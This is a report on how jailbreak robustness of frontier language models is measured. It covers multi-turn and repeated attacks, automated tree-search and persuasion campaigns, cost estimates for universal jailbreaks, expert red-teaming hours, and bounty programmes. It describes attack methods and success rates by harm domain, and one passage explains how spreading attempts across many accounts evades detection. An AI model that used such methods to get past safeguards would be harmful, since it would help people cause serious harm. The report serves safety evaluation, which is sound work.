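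Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal, so their results don't show that conversation caused the whole gap. The single-turn and multi-turn tests sorted their requests into different categories, so the requests may have differed in difficulty. Cisco chose some prompts because they tended to succeed, so the rates are a poor guide to how often attacks work in ordinary use. Conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation probably affect one another, so the results are less certain than the number of attacks suggests. The study also aimed to test the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product.

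Cisco sells AI security products, including AI Defense. In its announcement of the results, Conley and Chang recommend protection outside the model and say the findings are meant to inform products like AI Defense. An earlier Cisco study of eight open models had found multi-turn success rates two to ten times higher than single-turn rates, and Conley and Chang combine the two studies to call multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". Cisco's commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and some multi-turn attacks worked on each of the 15 models. But the three Nova models count against any general rule that conversation makes attacks more successful.

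### Conversation or repeated attempts?

Early comparisons of multi-turn and single-prompt attacks did not isolate the effect of conversation. *M2S* (2025) cites work in which people got past models' defences in more than 70% of cases by conversing with them, while automated single prompts had single-digit success rates against strong defences. Those tests differed in who was attacking, a person or software, as well as in the number of turns. A conversation also gives an attacker several chances, which helps even if nothing carries over from one turn to the next.

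If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technique that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, even though repetition doesn't make the technique itself any better.

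They also tested repetition without any jailbreak by sending 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. A judge model found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since it had 100 chances per request to make one, but a single refusal is still weak evidence of what the model will do on the next try.

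*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time within five, and attributes the increase to steering and feedback. By the formula, five independent attempts at 35% would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 0.88), so on this calculation the conversation added nothing over repeated single-turn attempts.

But that calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the requests succeed 70% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 35%, but five independent attempts would succeed on only about 50% of the requests, because repetition can't help with the impossible half. The 86% figure would then be strong evidence that conversation helps. We can't tell from the two published averages which case is closer to the truth.

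*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by estimating how difficulty varies between requests. In their model, the share of requests that still fail after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a depends on how many very hard requests there are. If a is 0.4, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces that share to about 16% of its previous value. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one technique did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

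Zhang and colleagues tested how much the success of multi-turn attacks depends on the number of messages sent to the model. They ran five methods on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 messages per request and then with at most ten. Against GPT-5, the strongest method's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, and another method's fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's rate hardly changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8%. In a separate test, prompts generated repeatedly from Crescendo's one fixed plan eventually did about as well as a method that prepared a new plan for each run.

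*MultiBreak* (2026) provides the best evidence that conversation itself helps jailbreaks succeed. It compared single prompts with conversations that had the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and some prompts that were harmless alone became effective as part of a dialogue. But a conversation of up to six messages counted as one attempt, so it had more chances to succeed than a single prompt. The single prompts also came from a different program, which may have written weaker ones.

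Other researchers started with finished conversations and tested how much of each one the attack needed. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025), the later version of *M2S*, reports that condensing multi-turn attacks into one message raised their success rate by up to 17.5 points. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the attacker's earliest messages and ran the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. On average, about half the messages were enough to get as far as the original attack had. In successful two-message attacks, the second message was enough by itself more than half the time.

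Much of the value of a conversation therefore seems to come from finding the right request. The attacker learns from each reply what to try next, and once a wording succeeds, many of the steps that led to it are unnecessary. But the longer attacks still needed about half of their messages to work, so the earlier messages also seem to contribute directly. To separate the two effects, a test would have to compare single prompts and conversations with the same aims, the same number of messages and equally skilled attackers.

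Repetition also exposes the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the developer. Someone who makes 90 failed attempts from one account will escape notice only about 1% of the time, because 0.95^90 is about 0.01. If the same person makes three failed attempts from each of 30 accounts, each account has only a 14% chance of detection. The developer would catch about four accounts, and the rest could continue unless the developer could link them to those four.

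## Automated attack campaigns against current models

Testers now automate most of this repetition. One language model writes the attacks, the model under test replies, and judge models decide which replies are harmful, so a small team can try thousands of requests on each new release. Most teams report an attack success rate, the number of confirmed successes divided by the number of attempts. Others estimate how much money an attacker would have to spend. Both measures depend on what the testers count as an attempt and as a success, which explains why some results seem to contradict each other.

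### A new attack for each request

Nicola Franco ran one automated attack campaign for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* describes attempts to get models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. The paper's first version, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, and a success counted only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

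Franco used four families of attack. Static attacks applied six fixed disguises and framings, such as encodings and role play, regardless of the target model's replies. In persuasion attacks, an attacking model rewrote each request once, using arguments that sway people, without seeing the target's reply. In iterative refinement, the attacking model read each refusal and revised the prompt. In tree search, it wrote several versions of a prompt, kept those that a scoring model rated most promising, and developed them further for up to three rounds.

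Tree search worked best against all three models. It got confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 8.5% of requests, from Fable 5 on 5.0% and from Fable 5.1 on 8.8%. Iterative refinement, which Franco ran on only some of the requests, succeeded 7.7% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5. Persuasion succeeded 3.0% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. The static attacks succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco ran only tree search and persuasion against Fable 5.1. The combined success rate for those two families was 2.7% against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

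These rates count attempts differently. A whole tree search counts as one attempt, even though it may send the target dozens of messages, while each of the six static disguises applied to a request counts separately. Whether measured per attempt or per request, the static attacks, which use well-known disguises in their standard forms, no longer achieve much against these models. They succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so even if every success involved a different request, they worked on only about 1% of the requests.

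Franco attributes the difference to adaptation, but this may be only part of the reason. About half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models needed only one round, presumably before the attacker had any refusals to learn from. Writing several new prompts for each request may therefore matter about as much as revising them.

The three models also failed on different subjects. On phishing and ransomware, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against Opus 4.8 and almost never against the Fable models, probably because Fable's classifiers cover hacking. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate overall but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. None of the ten categories is devoted to chemical or biological weapons, so the averages are a poor guide to how well the models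 resist attacks involving the harms that developers guard against most heavily.

### Why the newest model did worst

More attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, and about two thirds of the additional successes came from persuasion. A single attempt with a rewritten request worked almost as often against Fable 5.1 as a full tree search.

Part of the difference comes from how often each model answered. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that returns many of them gets a lower attack success rate. In the shared tests, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the attempts, Fable 5 answered 56% and Fable 5.1 answered 76%. When Franco counted only the answered attempts, the tree search rates were much closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The persuasion rates stayed far apart, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Franco concludes that Fable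 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from answering less often, while Fable 5.1 really had become easier to persuade.

Whether empty replies distort the comparison depends on what it is meant to measure. Some of them were probably requests that a classifier blocked with no fallback in place, and these count as failed attacks if the aim is to measure how well the whole product is protected. Excluding empty replies gives a better idea of how the model behaves once a request gets through, but the models are then still being compared on different sets of prompts. The study also included no harmless requests, so its results can't show whether Fable 5 achieved its low rate by turning away many legitimate users.

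Franco also changed the attacking model between rounds. He used a modified version of Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, a stronger attacker was available, and Franco switched to a modified Qwen3.8 27B. Fable 5.1 may have done worse partly because it faced a better attacker.

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. The two attackers were similar in size and came from the same model family, although the second was from a newer generation. Under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker alone would not produce. A stronger attacker should also have raised the rates for tree search and persuasion by similar amounts, but the rate for persuasion rose far more. This last argument is not very strong, because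 a newer attacker could improve persuasion much more than tree search. Persuasion gives the attacker one chance, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, whereas tree search can recover from a bad first prompt.

The scoring model in the tree search also changed. In the later round, the attacker scored its own results, and the judges reviewed only the answers it flagged. They confirmed 94% of those, compared with 60% for Fable 5, so the new scorer was probably stricter and may have discarded some real successes. That would make Fable 5.1's tree-search rate too low. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would resolve much of this uncertainty, but Franco has not done so. He treats the direction of the change as reliable, but not its size.

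### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of finding a single technique that works repeatedly, whereas Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models and some of their predecessors in June and July 2026. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

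Timm and colleagues built 1,500 static attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined the components at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose the combinations for the other 500. Each attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. They tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests, or 54, in at least one domain.

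Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 the red-teamer chose, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Random and expert attacks worked well on nearly the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones.

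The leaderboard's best-known figures, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are average costs per universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks for that model gives total spending of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so they also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first that works. This person tests each attack on eight requests and gives only the promising ones a full test of 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that an attack is reliable. The expected cost is

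c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of sending one request, and s is the share of attacks that pass the short test. The bracketed term is the average number of requests sent for each attack. N is the number of attacks in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so N / W is roughly how many the attacker has to try. R corrects for successful attacks that are variations on one idea. It equals 1 if they are all distinct and rises as they become more alike, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas.

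Suppose each request costs 5 cents, a tenth of the attacks pass the short test, 20 in 1,000 are expected to pass both, and R is 1.5. The attacker uses an average of 17.5 requests per attack, which cost about 88 cents, and tries about 50 attacks. The total is about $44, and multiplying by R raises it to about $66.

With their real data, Timm and colleagues estimated the following costs of finding a first universal jailbreak in each domain.

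| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |

The estimates assume that the attacker uses the short test to save money. Without it, the median cost across the domains would rise from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini, though the order of the models would stay the same.

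FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. This is far below the $206 in the table, apparently because it is again the average over the whole batch. The announcement also states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support that, because $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology against Grok 4.5.

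### What "none found" means

For every domain marked "none found", Timm and colleagues give a cost of more than $14,200, meaning they are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. They calculate this bound from repeated failures. If 0.3% of random attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 would all fail would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300 before finding one that works.

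The limit is the same for every model and domain where FAR.AI found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. It reflects the size of the test, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covers only attacks from FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone with a different idea might find a jailbreak on the first day.

The biology results are less certain than the others. Timm and colleagues compared their automated scoring with human labels and found that it missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten expert attacks did reach that threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but a technique that narrowly missed it could still be very useful to an attacker.

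Grok 4.5 eliminated those ten biology jailbreaks but did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Like the comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, this suggests that developers can't assume a new version is safer in every respect. Greater capability doesn't bring much protection either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

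### Newer models and an open one

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, includes several newer models from OpenAI and Google. Gray Swan measures the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on those about biological weapons. It was 2.3% and 3.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

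These percentages are low, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone making 100 of them would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra on biological weapons, and more than 99% against Neon. The true chances are probably lower because requests differ in difficulty. Still, halving the success rate per attempt may do little to stop a persistent attacker unless the developer also notices the failed attempts.

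Gray Swan also runs public contests, which provide attacks for its tests. In one that ran from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8%. About a quarter of the participants succeeded, averaging more than 130 breaks each, and the rest never did, so the overall rate is not typical of either group. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

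A model could score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing everything. The Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, is meant to correct for this by giving models both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index draws on four public tests and one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so that the firm doesn't have to settle disputed cases. Nvidia and Microsoft, which also make models, helped develop the list of risks published alongside the index, but choosing uncontroversial harms leaves less room to favour anyone.

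A score that combines resistance to attacks with answering harmless questions is useful to a business choosing a model. But the score can rise even when resistance falls slightly, if the model gets much better at answering harmless questions. The two parts are therefore more informative separately for anyone interested in jailbreaks.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own computers, without safety classifiers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it without a developer monitoring their account. A malicious user would have no reason to add a classifier, so the test is realistic.

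Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards gave little protection against some jailbreaks. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, introduced the model in October 2026 and said it planned to publish the weights (*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, AsiaOne, 2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of the model on harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Testing only direct requests would have made the model look very safe, because it complied with just 0.3% of them, but with jailbreaks it complied with up to 99.4%.

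Moonshot had also reduced the model's ability to help with hacking. Such a limit could be more useful than refusal training for an open model, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge or skill that the model doesn't have. But compliance rates don't measure the quality of the answers, so they can't be used to judge whether the reduction worked. If an open model turns out to be easy to jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, raises the same problem.

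### Why the measures rank models differently

Three hypothetical models show how the choice of measure can change how models rank. Against Model A, one technique in 20 works on every request and the others never work. Against Model B, every technique works on the same 10% of requests and no others. Against Model C, each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, whatever the technique or request.

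| Model | Success per attempt | Chance of an answer to a given request within 50 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 92% | One technique in 20 |
| B | 10% | 10% | None |
| C | 5% | 92% | None |

Model B looks the least safe per attempt, but an attacker can get only 10% of its harmful answers, however long they try. Models A and C have identical rates in the first two columns, but an attacker who finds the right technique against A can then get every answer on the first try, while an attacker against C has to search again for each request.

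Similarly, tree search got harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 to 667 of Franco's requests, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the model. The two studies used different tests, so the results are compatible. Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each of several thousand requests, many of them about subjects such as fraud or manipulation. Timm and colleagues required one fixed attack to work on at least 54 of 72 requests about a single kind of weapon or about hacking.

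Studies also count attempts differently. Gray Swan's contest counts each message a person sends, so someone whose only success comes on the tenth message has a success rate of 10%. Franco would count a successful tree search of the same length as one success in one attempt, or 100%. The two rates are not directly comparable, even though both are called success per attempt.

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on what the provider charges. If SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, doubled its prices, the estimate would double even though the safeguards were no better. FAR.AI's figures also leave out the work of building the toolkit and the risk that the provider suspends the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues present the figures as a comparison between models, not as the price a real attacker would pay.

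The best measure depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one harmful answer cares about the chance of getting it within the number of tries they can make. Someone planning a long project, with dozens of questions in one domain, would benefit much more from a universal jailbreak. The success rate per attempt matters most to the developer, who has to estimate how many failed attempts its monitoring will have a chance to detect.

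### What fixed toolkits miss

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its toolkit because they cost too much to run on every combination of attack, model and request. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said on *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test. The omission matters most for the models that did best. Timm and colleagues write that static attacks tend to reach a limit against well-defended models, while adaptive attacks can be especially effective against them.

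Franco's results for Fable 5 fit that description. Static attacks got harmful answers to at most 17 of the 7,826 requests, while tree search succeeded on 393. A tester using only static attacks would have concluded that almost nothing could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Failing to find a universal jailbreak with a fixed toolkit is therefore good evidence that a model resists attackers who reuse known tricks, but weak evidence that it resists those who experiment. Human experts given enough hours broke every system in the tests Davies described.

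Toolkits also become less informative once developers know what is in them. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses. This was responsible, but a company could raise its next score by training its model to refuse those particular attacks without making it better at resisting new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise its attacks over time, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

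Safeguards also change after a test, sometimes without a change in the model's name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, that the biosecurity organisation now gives to models regularly. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' scores stayed about the same, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% within days. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August to block fewer requests, so the leaderboard's biology result for Fable 5 describes an outdated version of the safeguards.

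## Tests by human experts, bounty programmes and government institutes

Human testers can make up for much of what a fixed toolkit lacks. A skilled person can guess from a refusal what triggered the safeguard, then try an attack that isn't on any list. Developers hire such people before a release, offer rewards to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and work with government institutes.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards for most of the leading developers. Its red team poses as attackers, tries to get answers that break a company's policies, and reports what worked so the company can fix the weaknesses. Davies, who leads the team, gives OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as examples.

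These testers record how many hours of expert work a jailbreak took, because they nearly always succeed eventually and a pass or fail result would make every model look the same. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric", but it fits the developers' aim of making attacks slow enough for monitoring to catch.

### The UK institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It counts an attack as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, but sets no minimum share of requests that must succeed. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

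In biology, though, jailbreaking had become much harder. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse. For another leading system, released six months later, an expert had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

That ratio compares one successful search with one other, so luck could have affected it a good deal. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of a search, the second search will take at least r times as long as the first with probability

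1 / (1 + r/k)

where k is the true ratio between the average search times. If the two systems were equally hard to break, k would be 1, and a 42-fold gap would turn up only about 2% of the time. If the second system were really ten times as hard, a gap that large would turn up about 19% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the true ratio could plausibly be nearer 10 than 40.

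The formula also wrongly assumes that both experts searched in the same way. The first applied an attack that someone else had published. Some of the 40-fold rise is therefore the difference between using a known attack and inventing one, and a developer could produce a similar rise by blocking only the published attacks. That would still be worth doing, since most novices depend on attacks they can copy.

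The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, also cautions that the tests behind the 40-fold figure may not indicate risk, because they measured whether the models complied, not whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

### Where the improvement stops

The hours vary as much between types of request and between developers as they do over time. The table combines the institute's comparison of the two systems with two other comparisons from Davies's December 2025 talk.

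| What differed | Faster jailbreak | Slower jailbreak | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
| Developer, latest models | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

A single model can thus be very hard to jailbreak on biology and very easy on almost everything else. Davies thinks this explains much of the public confusion when a company publishes strong results for a new model and people post offensive or harmful output from it within hours. Both the results and the posts can be accurate, because the company concentrated its defences on a narrow set of requests and the posts usually concern something else.

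The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much a company has invested in building and testing its defences, and to which of its products get the strongest ones. Some subjects are also easier to defend. If a type of request has few innocent uses, a developer can block nearly all such requests without annoying many customers. Even in well-defended subjects, the institute found gaps, including some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

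Open-weight models have improved much less, because anyone can cheaply remove their refusal training. The institute has seen early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill while preserving harmless ones, but it considers the method's precision and effectiveness unproven.

The institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Building a model with a given ability quickly gets cheaper, so somebody will eventually offer the same ability with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay that point, giving governments and companies time to prepare, which the institute calls an adaptation buffer. This is a good reason to value an increase from ten minutes to seven hours in the time needed to find an attack, even though the attack still succeeds. But once someone publishes a working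 attack, other people can use it in minutes until the developer fixes it.

### Results since December 2025

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that got past two of the leading classifiers. The attack was flagged many times in the process, so the institute recommends monitoring for patterns across traffic as well as checking single exchanges.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. Because this figure doesn't concern biology, it can't be a third point in the biology series, and it is more interesting to compare it with the ten minutes that Davies had quoted for harmful requests outside biology. The models may not be comparable, but the gap would make sense if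 OpenAI had since extended its stronger defences to computer security.

Hours recorded in different years also come from testers of different ability. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he expected this to continue. A safeguard that takes six hours to break in 2026, when testers have better tools and two more years of experience, may be stronger than one that took six hours in 2024. The recorded hours could therefore stay flat for years while safeguards improved, or fall without any safeguard getting worse.

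### What bounty programmes have found

A bounty programme brings in many more people than an institute can employ and pays them for results. Anthropic ran one for two months on an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers and published the outcome in early 2025. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the system and could earn up to $15,000. None of them got answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. However, this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical as a product.

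In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved version that refused far fewer harmless requests. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Two equally strong systems could easily have produced these opposite results. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in a 3,000-hour test about 44% of the time (e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44). The figures therefore don't show that the first version was secure and the second was not, or that Anthropic gave up security to make the system usable.

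OpenAI used a similar design for its biology bounties in 2025, first for ChatGPT Agent and then for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions. Participants had to apply or be invited, and they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements keep dangerous material private, but outsiders learn what a bounty found only if the company publishes it.

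### How much a clean result is worth

The arithmetic that FAR.AI applied to failed attacks also applies to hours of testing. If testers find no universal jailbreak in H hours, and every hour has the same chance of success, one can be 95% confident that finding one takes more than H/3 hours on average. The 3,000 hours in Anthropic's first bounty give a lower limit of 1,000 hours. SC Media puts the public bounty on Claude Fable 5 at an estimated 1,000 hours with no universal jailbreak, which gives a lower limit of about 330 hours.

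These limits are reassuring if the attacker is an individual who would give up after a weekend, but less so if it is a government or a well-funded criminal group. One person working full time works 1,000 hours in about six months, and such a group could assign several people to the job.

Hours of testing are also not all equally useful, and treating them as equal usually makes a clean result look stronger than it is. The 183 people in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 16 hours each. If a very good tester could develop an attack only by studying one system for 40 hours, they would probably have missed it, and inviting another 183 people on the same terms would have doubled the total hours without helping much. Testers also differ in ability, and most participants in Gray Swan's contest never succeeded. A few of the best testers with plenty of time may therefore find more than a large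 crowd, so a report that gives only the total hours leaves out much of what a reader needs.

Test conditions can make a real attack look easier or harder than it is. A tester who knows how a classifier works, or can see why it blocked a request, should find weaknesses faster than a criminal who sees only the refusal. Authorised testers can also fail thousands of times without losing their accounts. The hours spent in a test may therefore understate how long a real attacker would need. But a bounty ends on a fixed date, while an attacker can wait for a new technique or for the developer to change its safeguards. Testers who see only the finished chatbot, with no information about its defences, have less of an advantage over a real attacker, so their failure is weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

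A prize of $15,000 or $25,000 for reporting a jailbreak may attract a researcher who would enjoy the problem anyway, but it pays poorly for several hundred hours of expert work with a small chance of success. Someone who could sell a jailbreak or use it for crime has a reason not to report it.

The UK institute has no product to sell, so its findings are more credible than a developer's account of its own tests. But it works with Anthropic and OpenAI through what it calls voluntary collaborations, and a company that disliked the results could presumably withdraw. Its report also does not name the two systems in the 40-fold comparison, so customers can't use the figure to choose a safer product, and outsiders can't check it against other tests of the same models.

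When a large bounty turns up no universal jailbreak, that is good evidence that the participants could not easily find one in the version they attacked. A casual user is then less likely to stumble on one. But it is poor evidence that none exists, especially since the institute's experts had broken every system they tried.

### Why Anthropic paused general releases

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a grade on its own draft severity scale, for either Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, including ones that Anthropic already knew about. The strength of the finding depends on how hard people looked and on how Anthropic defines "critical".

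Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5 to be about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. It still gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin because the model was so capable, as it had done for Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier. When Opus 5.5 was tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers' requests pass through, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Such a model depends more on its classifiers because its own refusals stop fewer malicious requests. Its multi-turn results were uneven in the way Davies described. It behaved better in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

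This pattern of stronger models behind separate safeguards continued on November 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Gray Swan's results from the same month for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are success rates per attempt, which can't be converted into expert hours because an expert who learns from each failure does better than someone who repeats the same kind of attempt.

On November 30, three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches and is to last until the classifiers improve. The article confuses this pause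 with a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which was announced at the same time.

As the explanation is worded, the required standard depends on what the model can do. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break might be acceptable for a model that adds little to a textbook, but far too weak for one that can guide a beginner through a difficult task. A classifier that works as well as before can therefore become inadequate when the model improves. Anthropic had dealt with this in September by widening the safety margin, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely because a wider margin blocks more legitimate work.

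Companies have little to gain from announcing that their safeguards fall short, and Anthropic gave up sales by holding models back, so the admission deserves more weight than a claim of success would. But it also served Amodei's (2026) argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws that would slow the development of the most capable models, since the pause was an example of a company accepting such limits voluntarily. The explanation quoted by CyberScoop includes no success rate or number of expert hours that the classifiers must reach, so outsiders can't use it to judge when the pause should end.

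Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators at other developers too. Embedded evaluators could spend months on one system and learn how its defences work, which few bounty participants can do. The public will benefit most if they are also free to publish how long they searched and what they found.

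## Checking whether harmful content was really extracted

A success in any of these tests means that a person, or more often a judge model, labeled an answer harmful. That label can be wrong. The text may have come from a different model, or from a lucky attempt that nobody can reproduce. It may not answer the request, or it may give instructions that would fail. Checking for these problems removes many apparent successes and can also find real ones that a judge missed.

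### Which model wrote the answer

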